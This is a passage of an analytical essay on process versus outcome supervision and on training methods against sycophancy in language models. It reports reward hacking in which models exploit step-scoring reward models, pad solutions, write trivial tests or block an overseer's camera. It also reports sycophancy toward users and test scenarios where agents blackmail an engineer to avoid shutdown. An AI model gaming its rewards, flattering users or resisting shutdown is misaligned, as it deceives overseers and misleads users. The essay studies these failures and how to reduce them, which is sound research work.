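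Whether a step counts as correct depends on who checks it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human raters to mark the first major mistake in a solution, and treated every step from there on as incorrect. By that rule, Ana's lucky solution would score 0 out of 3. In a real example from the paper, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2, and got the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues count this as faulty reasoning. The automatic check that Palandye and colleagues use would probably give it full marks, because it compares only the calculations with those in a reference solution.

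### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they had the model write many solutions and trained it on those with the right final answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate full solutions written by people.

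Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model trained on labels for either final answers or reasoning steps. The table gives the share of wrong final answers, and the share of right answers with at least one mistake in the reasoning.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
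|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model (answers) | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model (answers) | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model (steps) | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reward model (answers) | Reward model (answers) | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reward model (steps) | Reward model (steps) | 12.9% | 3.8% |

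Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions and needed only a few tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But the reasoning behind the right answers was faulty much more often when models were trained on final answers.

More surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers also judged individual steps well. Its judgments agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a reward model to recognize a good step than to work out the answer. If so, training on final answers can sometimes teach a model to judge reasoning steps.

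The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 3.4% figure would be 0% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

Uesato and colleagues point out that mathematics also makes outcome supervision look better than it would in some other areas, because a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, bad behavior may lead to good results. For example, an assistant could raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback where it doesn't.

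In 2023 Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. A reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution to 78% of the test problems, compared with about 72% for one trained on final answers. The two studies don't really conflict, because Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study, and harder problems leave more room for a good step-trained reward model to help.

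*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why checking steps might help. If the right answer to every training problem containing the word "altogether" were the sum of all its numbers, a model could earn full outcome reward by adding them, which is easier to learn than working out how to solve the problem. More problems of the same kind wouldn't help, because the shortcut would work on those too. Someone who checked the steps would notice that the reasoning doesn't follow.

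The argument is plausible but depends heavily on its assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the shortcut predicts the training reward so well that real reasoning adds nothing, and that a model using the shortcut can't write steps that pass inspection. They allow for an imperfect checker as long as its blind spots differ from the model's shortcuts. That last assumption is reasonable for a checker that only reads finished solutions. It is much less safe when developers train the model on the checker's scores, because training then favors any solution whose flaws the checker misses.

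### Choosing solutions and training on scores

Lightman and colleagues used step scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. People who cite their result in favor of process supervision sometimes overlook this, but it matters because a flaw in a reward model does far more damage in training than in choosing among finished solutions.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a model's solutions contains a trick that earns an undeserved perfect score. If a reward model picks the best of eight solutions, it will pick one with the trick in at most about 8 cases in 10,000, because at least one of the eight must contain it. Now suppose that developers train the model on the same scores, with the trick scoring 1, everything else scoring 0.5, and β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the original model, at 0.05. The formula for the optimum in preference training multiplies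 the odds of the trick by e^10, or about 22,000, so the trick appears in about 69% of solutions. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) show how different the two uses can be. They trained two process reward models on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gave to each possible location of the first mistake.

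The two reward models were about equally good at picking a correct solution from eight, succeeding on 60.0% and 60.1% of problems, averaged over three test sets. At least one of the eight was correct on 69.1% of problems, so both missed a fair number of correct solutions. They produced very different results when used as rewards for training. With the reward model trained on human labels, training collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds for one mathematics model and after several hundred for a smaller one. With the label-free reward model, both mathematics models finished training without any sign of exploiting it.

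Step scores also helped somewhat. The smaller model averaged 47.3% on the three test sets after training on the label-free scores, compared with 43.2% after training on final answers alone. Even with the reward model that used human labels, the average had reached 45.8% in the last version saved before the collapse.

Gadetsky and colleagues cite a view that models will inevitably exploit a reward model when step scores are the only reward. Their result is only a partial counterexample, because a third, general-purpose model ended up exploiting both reward models when they trained it. They don't fully know why the label-free reward model held up better. Until somebody does, developers can't judge whether a reward model is safe to train on by how well it chooses solutions.

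### What exploitation looks like

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school contest, with step scores as the only reward. They did this with two publicly available process reward models and tracked answer accuracy separately.

One of these, from Skywork, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the researchers used its estimate at the last step as the score. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had changed, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without altering the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had scored 0.246 before training, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

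The other, from Qwen, checks steps for mistakes, and the researchers scored each response by its lowest-scoring step. The model being trained reached a perfect score within 100 rounds, but its accuracy dropped to zero. It had learned to respond to every problem with a single sentence stating that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence scored highly because it contained no mistakes.

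Any reward that only penalizes wrong steps has this weakness. Rewarding the fraction of correct steps has it too, since a single true but useless step scores 1 out of 1. Supporters of outcome accountability make a similar complaint about people who are accountable only for their methods.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. The evidence that training can exploit these models is strong, but the broader conclusion goes too far because the problems were so hard for such a small model that it produced hardly any correct reasoning for training to reinforce. Gadetsky and colleagues used more manageable problems and got real improvements. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

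### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

It makes sense to combine step scores with answer checks if step scores are informative but exploitable and answer checks are reliable but provide little information. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. When every solution is wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts about 66% of the time (0.95^8).

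Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a small Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems. Their method uses the answer checker alone whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, it switches to step scores. Each step then gets credit for its own score and for those of all the steps after it:

credit for step *j* = *r*(*j*) + *r*(*j* + 1) + … + *r*(last step)

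The method then subtracts the group's average credit from each step's credit and divides by the standard deviation, so a step gets a positive score only if it earned more credit than the average step for the same problem.

The table shows the small model's accuracy averaged over six sets of test problems. "Whole-solution score" means the researchers multiplied the step scores together and rewarded the solution as a whole.

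| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Final answers, corrected GRPO | 26.6% |
| Whole-solution score, always on | 10.0% |
| Whole-solution score, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Credit for each step, always on | 21.7% |
| Credit for each step, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Using the answer checker to determine when step scores count prevented most of the damage they did on their own. It is less clear whether step scores add much to a good method without them, since VeriGate beat the corrected version of GRPO by only 1.2 points. The paper reports an improvement of about 20% over standard GRPO, but this figure averages the percentage gains on each test set, and most of it comes from one contest where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. With a larger model the differences were smaller: 42.0% for standard GRPO, 40.9%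 for the whole-solution score and 43.6% for VeriGate.

Agrawal and colleagues also scored solutions to especially hard problems with a second process reward model that was not used in training. Solutions from the model trained on whole-solution scores averaged 0.51 on the reward model used in training, but only 0.03 on the second one. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This is good evidence that the high scores reflected the peculiarities of one reward model. Agrawal and colleagues also take the results as a sign that VeriGate improves reasoning, but this is harder to accept because fewer than 2% of the answers were correct under either method.

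They prove that a model can't gain by raising the credit for every step in a group by the same amount. But a model could still gain by padding its solutions. If some stylistic habit adds a little to the score of every step, a solution with twice as many steps gets about twice as much extra credit at its first step.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model, with half a billion weights, on GSM8K without a learned reward model. A program checked the model's steps against the calculations in the reference solutions. They varied how much of the reward came from the steps, measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems, and rated whether the reasoning was valid on 45 of them.

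| Share of reward from steps | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 10 of 45 |
| 90% | 61.1% | 27 of 45 |
| 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% | 53.8% | 18 of 45 |

Rewarding only steps gave the most accurate answers. However, the model trained this way had the least valid reasoning of the three that the researchers rated, which contradicts the paper's summary that rewarding only steps also gave more valid steps. The model also wrote longer solutions and often contradicted itself, perhaps because each additional matching step could increase its reward.

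This "process" reward partly depends on the outcome, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the final answer. It works like partial credit on an exam. A small model that rarely gets a whole problem right can learn more from partial credit than from a reward that is almost always zero, and this may fully explain the gap in accuracy. Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once and give no margins of error. They suggest that the 10% mixture did worse than final answers alone because the two rewards conflicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

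### Approving an action before its results are known

So far a "step" has been a line of reasoning, but when a model acts as an agent, its steps also change the world, and an early action can make a later evaluation easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *MONA*, named after their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

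reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with someone's opinion of them:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, considers an action's likely future effects when judging it, but training does not credit the action for rewards that come later. An action that secretly sets up a large later reward therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea at the time.

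In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded first for writing valid and correct tests, and then for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which a poor program could pass. Under MONA, the program's success did not affect the reward for the tests. The model earned less reward this way but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same scores, and the result held across ten training runs. However, the setting was artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had more to learn.

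Another experiment used a grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box is worth 1 point, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but one trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which brought it closer to the point where blocking the camera earns more points.

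Their third experiment, on loan decisions, illustrates the more general problem that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can change the writing more than the behavior. MONA again prevented the unwanted behavior, but only while approval came from an overseer's judgment. The behavior returned when the researchers based approval on what happened after another copy of the model finished the task.

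MONA is therefore an unusually pure form of process accountability, in which the overseer must judge an action without seeing how it turns out. This can encourage conformity, as Prat's example of the fund manager illustrates. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar risk because they worry about agents that can tamper with the results.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply wins approval immediately, without a long plan for the method to interrupt. An agent still has a reason to make its actions look good to the overseer. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, such as move 37 by the program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems probably don't need MONA, and offer it as a method for much more capable ones.

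### Three arrangements called "process"

It is tempting to read the research on people and the research on models as evidence about the same thing, since both compare process with outcome. But "process" covers three quite different arrangements:

- explaining oneself to someone whose standard is unknown, as volunteers did in most laboratory experiments
- being scored against published guidelines, as in the ten-month forecasting tournament
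- being optimized against a fixed scoring model, as in training on step scores

The early case for process accountability came from people who had to explain themselves. Patil and colleagues suspected that its benefits depended on these people not knowing the evaluator's standard, which meant they had to imagine what a critic might object to.

During optimization, the model produces thousands of solutions, and the score for each one shifts its weights toward whatever the scoring model rewards. This happens without anyone imagining a critic. The standard may be unknown at the beginning, but the model's behavior soon comes to reflect it, including its faults. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, this took fewer than 100 rounds. A fixed scoring model gives the same empty opening sentence the same high score every time, whereas an interviewer who heard it from every volunteer would ask a follow-up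 question or change her mind about its value.

Evidence about people explaining themselves to a stranger therefore doesn't establish that training a model on step scores will make it reason better. Process accountability doesn't reliably improve human judgment, and training on step scores lacks the mechanism that was supposed to produce the improvement.

The forecasting tournament is a closer comparison, because some members of its process group may have picked up habits that looked diligent but didn't help, much as a model picks up a rewarded style. But these forecasters received few scores and could ignore any they thought were silly, while a model in training can't decide to ignore its reward in this way. The tournament therefore gives us a reason to look for the problem in models, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is.

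The success of process supervision in models also doesn't show that accountability improves human judgment. Process supervision helped on mathematics problems partly because the labels identified which steps were wrong. Volunteers who expect an interview about their reasoning get no such information.

### Evaluators without opinions

Some evaluators, such as programs called proof checkers, have no views that a model could flatter. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A and then B. A is still true, because it was the first assumption, so B implies A. Each line names the rule or the earlier line that justifies it, and a proof checker can confirm that the rule applies.

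A proof checker's result does not depend on whether the user believes the theorem, the proof sounds confident, or a professor has endorsed it. If the worker in the invented example were judged this way, the overheard remark would be worthless to him, because no one would pay him for matching his boss's opinion.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes predicting that a step is correct from checking it. It argues that a process reward model only predicts, and so brings back, at the level of steps, the weaknesses that automatic answer checks had removed. The paper proposes building solutions from operations that each declare the kind of input they take and output they give, so that a program can check whether every step fits those declarations. A check like this would catch a step that feeds a word into a sum, but it wouldn't by itself catch one that adds two numbers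 when the problem calls for subtracting them.

Even a perfect proof checker checks only the formal statement it receives. If someone mistranslates the original question into formal language, a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass. Tests for computer programs have the same limitation, since a program that passes every test can still fail in a case nobody thought to include. Farquhar and colleagues' model exploited this limitation when it wrote its own tests, and incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' study also passed every test the evaluators tried.

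A proof checker also can't judge whether a result is worth knowing or whether the reader will understand it. Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be stated formally, such as whether a man was wrong to leave his trash on a branch or whether a business plan is good. Developers who want a model to answer such questions well still need the preferences of people, or of models that imitate them. These are also the questions on which users are most likely to have an opinion they want the model to share.

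## Training methods that hide, vary or replace the evaluator's views

When a model's reward has to depend on someone's opinion, the model can learn to please that person. The 1989 experiment suggests hiding the opinion from the model, because people who don't know their audience's views can't win approval just by agreeing, and they have a reason to imagine objections.

Hiding a user's opinion from a model reproduces only the first of these effects. The subjects in that experiment who were not accountable to anyone also had no partner's view to copy, yet their thoughts were about as simple as those of people who knew their audience's views.

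### Turning opinions into questions

The easiest way to hide a user's opinion from a model is to leave it out of the prompt. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They had a model rewrite each question as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, in several versions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and two judge models rated the sycophancy of each reply from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions scored close to zero, while replies to the other versions scored higher by 24% of the scale, and the scores rose with the certainty the user expressed.

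The researchers then tried three ways to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. The table shows how much each one lowered the odds of a reply reaching any given sycophancy score, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model.

| Treatment | Odds divided by |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 1.9 |
| Have the model turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 2.6 |
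| Have another model turn it into a question and pass on only the question | 5.4 |

The last treatment worked best, and it is the only one in which the answering model never sees the user's opinion.

These scores may exaggerate the benefit. The judges looked for faults such as excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree, and a question gives a reply less to agree with. The experiment also can't show whether the replies became more accurate, because the questions had no clear answers.

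Questions can reveal opinions too. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker". A model that answers the question as asked accepts that the coworker is the difficult one. A user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether they are an allergen, because the model then "can't predict what you want to hear."

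### Training a model to ignore the opinion

Consistency training aims to make such rewriting unnecessary. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a version that Chua and colleagues had introduced, which has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no opinion attached.
2. The researchers add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
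3. They train the model to give its original answer to the new prompt.

If *y* is the original answer, training minimizes

−ln π(*y* | question with the opinion added)

where π is the probability that the model gives that answer. This quantity is 0.69 when the probability is 50% and 0.11 when it is 90%. A second version works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It penalizes the squared difference between the activity with and without the opinion, over the stretch of text with which both prompts end.

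The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on a separate set of questions.

| Model | Before | After matching answers | After matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same questions without an opinion changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in any model.

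We shouldn't expect a model to reach 100% here, because it will sometimes choose the user's wrong answer through its own mistake. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting how often a model picks that answer when nobody has suggested it. Irpan and colleagues did not, but another of their experiments gives a rough upper limit. When they overwrote the smallest model's internal activity with its activity from the prompt without an opinion, it avoided the user's answer 86% of the time. By that estimate, training closed between a third and two fifths of the gap between the model's original rate and 86%.

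The results also depended on where the target answers came from. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy when the user gave no opinion fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. They also tried preference training that rewarded Gemini's original answer over the one it gave after the user offered an opinion. Gemini then avoided the user's answer 73% of the time, down from 86%, so rewarding independence directly can make a model more likely to conform.

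Consistency training can't correct a model that was wrong to begin with, because it treats the original answer as the target. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can make existing misbehavior worse. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. A model should take it into account when a user says "I think it's A, because the label says so," since that offers evidence for the answer and not just a preference like "I like answer A."

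This training in effect teaches a model to answer as if it had no audience. That should reduce conformity, but the training doesn't reward the model for anticipating objections.

### Considering the opposite opinion

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, come closer to pre-emptive self-criticism by having a model ask what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. Their measure of sycophancy uses the same comparison. For yes-or-no questions, it is

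*S* = log₁₀ [P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no)]

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid division by zero. A score of 0 means that the suggestion makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that the model says yes ten times as often when the user favors yes. A negative score means that the model leans against the user. Most earlier measures treat zero as the best possible score and so, as Parikh points out, can't detect a model that has gone from agreeing too much to disagreeing too much.

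Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 contentious questions from debate websites. Their method puts ten worked examples in the prompt, each with five steps. In these steps, the model identifies what the user suggests, considers what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, answers from general knowledge, answers while ignoring the user, and then gives a final answer.

With users who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model says yes about 25 times as often when the user favors that answer, and 0.02 means about 1.05 times as often. Most of the other models also ended up near zero. The exceptions were Gemma 3 4B, which still scored 0.37 with such users, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had already leaned against them and moved further, to −0.37. Telling the models not to be sycophantic was much less reliable, and made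 Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

The improvement may, however, come from written reasoning rather than from considering the opposite opinion. Models that received the simple instruction had to answer in one word, while those following the five steps could write out some reasoning first. Feng and colleagues had already found that written reasoning usually reduces sycophancy. A fairer comparison would let models reason at the same length without mentioning the opposite view. Some of the questions may also have been unclear. For example, the paper includes the question of whether cancel culture promotes accountability or suppresses free speech, which can't sensibly be answered yes or no.

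Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether their method made a model ignore evidence, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to facts for or against a claim. They report this test for only one model. Their method changes the prompt, not the model's weights. They suggest training on pairs of opposite suggestions as a next step, but warn that a model could score well by hedging or always disagreeing.

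### Debate before a judge

In debate, a training method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge rewards the winner. This should favor arguments that survive criticism. For example, an opponent might have shown Wen and colleagues' evaluators an input on which a program they approved would fail.

Debate gives the judge more information, but it doesn't hide the judge's preferences from the debaters. An opponent can help only if the judge recognizes a good objection. If the judge shares the user's mistake, the debater who defends it has an advantage. Two models that argue before the same judge thousands of times can also both learn which style of argument wins.

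### How rewards reveal a fixed evaluator's tastes

Feedback makes it difficult for any training method to keep the evaluator's views unknown to a model. The model gets so much feedback that its answers soon reflect even a weak preference of the evaluator's, whereas a volunteer in an experiment gets none before meeting a stranger.

Suppose a rater prefers answers with a certain political slant 55% of the time. If she had no preference, the share of slanted answers she chose in *n* comparisons would typically differ from 50% by about

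0.5 / √*n*

With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a share of 55% would be two standard errors from an even split and hard to dismiss as chance. Preference training normally uses far more comparisons.

Hiding the user's opinion doesn't stop a model from learning the raters' opinions. Even if developers deleted every opinion from their prompts, raters comparing answers about the death penalty could still favor those they agreed with. The model would then give the raters' view to everyone. Consistency training would leave this bias in place, and the model could get a perfect score on SWAY, because its answers wouldn't depend on the user's opinion.

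### Evaluators with different tastes

Developers could instead use many evaluators with different preferences. In a hypothetical case with three evaluators, each gives 1 point for a correct answer. The first also adds 1.5 points for a left-wing slant and subtracts 1.5 for a right-wing one, the second does the reverse, and the third ignores slant.

If only the first evaluator scores the answers, a wrong answer with a left-wing slant gets 1.5 points and a correct, neutral one gets 1, so training favors the slant. If all three evaluators score equally often and the model has no information about which one is scoring, the slanted answer averages 0 and the correct one still averages 1. Training then favors the correct answer, because accuracy is the only quality all three reward.

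Suppose all three evaluators also give 1.5 points for sounding certain. On a question where the evidence is unclear, a confident wrong answer earns 1.5 points on average, and an honest account of the uncertainty earns 1. Adding more evaluators who share this bias doesn't change these averages, because averaging only cancels out tastes that differ between evaluators.

Varying the evaluators also fails if the model can tell from a prompt who will judge its answer, because it can then learn to slant the answer toward that evaluator's views. This is easier when raters write their own prompts. The model may also learn to be vague, since an answer that takes no position may offend nobody. People who expected to justify a purchase showed a similar tendency by choosing the middle option. To prevent this, evaluators have to be able to recognize a correct answer and reward it more than a vague one.

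Some indirect evidence suggests that a wider range of raters would help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much weaker preference for agreement in the Community Alignment dataset, whose raters came from five countries, than in Anthropic's data. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the difference to the variety of raters.

Using several AI models as judges may provide less variety than it seems to. Dubois and colleagues' two judges gave considerably different scores for how sycophantic replies were, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 giving higher scores than GPT-5. But this doesn't show that the judges have different biases, because one may just be stricter. Models trained on similar text and human ratings could easily miss the same problems.

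### Teaching the reasons for an answer

Developers can train a model on the reasons some answers are better, instead of changing who judges the answers. The most detailed evidence on this concerns misbehavior by AI agents, not sycophancy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests in which an agent could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

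The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant also resisted the temptation in these responses, but more often explained why. Training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and training on a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

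Training on scenarios like those in the tests produced good test results but did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

A different set of training conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, generalized better. It improved test results as much as the larger set did with about 1/28 as much text, and the model trained on it scored best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. The model probably learned something more general than how to pass the tests, since these conversations hardly resemble them.

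The evidence that the reasons made the difference is weaker. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. Without this rewriting, misbehavior on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both. The constitution is also a fixed standard, so this method replaces raters' tastes with principles that Anthropic chose. Those principles are at least written down, so outsiders can criticize them.

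Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic about this kind of training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found only that one kind of training carried over further than another. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Training a model to write good reasons will help less if it can reach its answers without writing them.

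OpenAI found that reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models' behavior on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that the newer models among them had less room to improve.

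### A test with evaluators the model has not met

Kutasov and colleagues compared results on familiar and unfamiliar tests. A similar experiment could show whether a model has learned to reason better or to please its evaluator. Researchers would train the model under one evaluator, then test it under others with different tastes. They would use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the evaluators.

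| What the model learned | Approval from the training evaluator | Approval from new evaluators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's tastes | Rises | Little change or falls | Little change |
| Tastes that evaluators share | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Better reasoning | Rises | Rises | Rises |

We couldn't tell the last two rows apart without the known answers. Agrawal and colleagues' model scored well only with the process reward model used to train it, so it seems to have learned what that one evaluator rewards. Wen and colleagues' reading model was trained on general votes and seems to have learned preferences that a separate group of readers shared.

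Researchers should train four copies of the same model. The first would have a single evaluator, and the second would have varied evaluators, with no indication of which one was scoring. The third would have the same varied evaluators, but the prompt would identify each one. The fourth would be rewarded only for correct answers, to show how much improvement was possible. If varied evaluators help because the model can't tailor its answers to them, the second copy should be more accurate than the third. If the two are equally accurate, any advantage over the first copy probably comes from averaging out the evaluators' errors.

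Researchers could also test the same models in a setup closer to the 1989 experiment. Before each question, the prompt would describe a reader who holds a certain view, a reader whose views are unknown, or no reader at all. If the human findings carry over, models should consider the most objections when they don't know the reader's views. That should make them more accurate on problems where every detail matters and less accurate on problems padded with irrelevant facts, like Robert's tennis.
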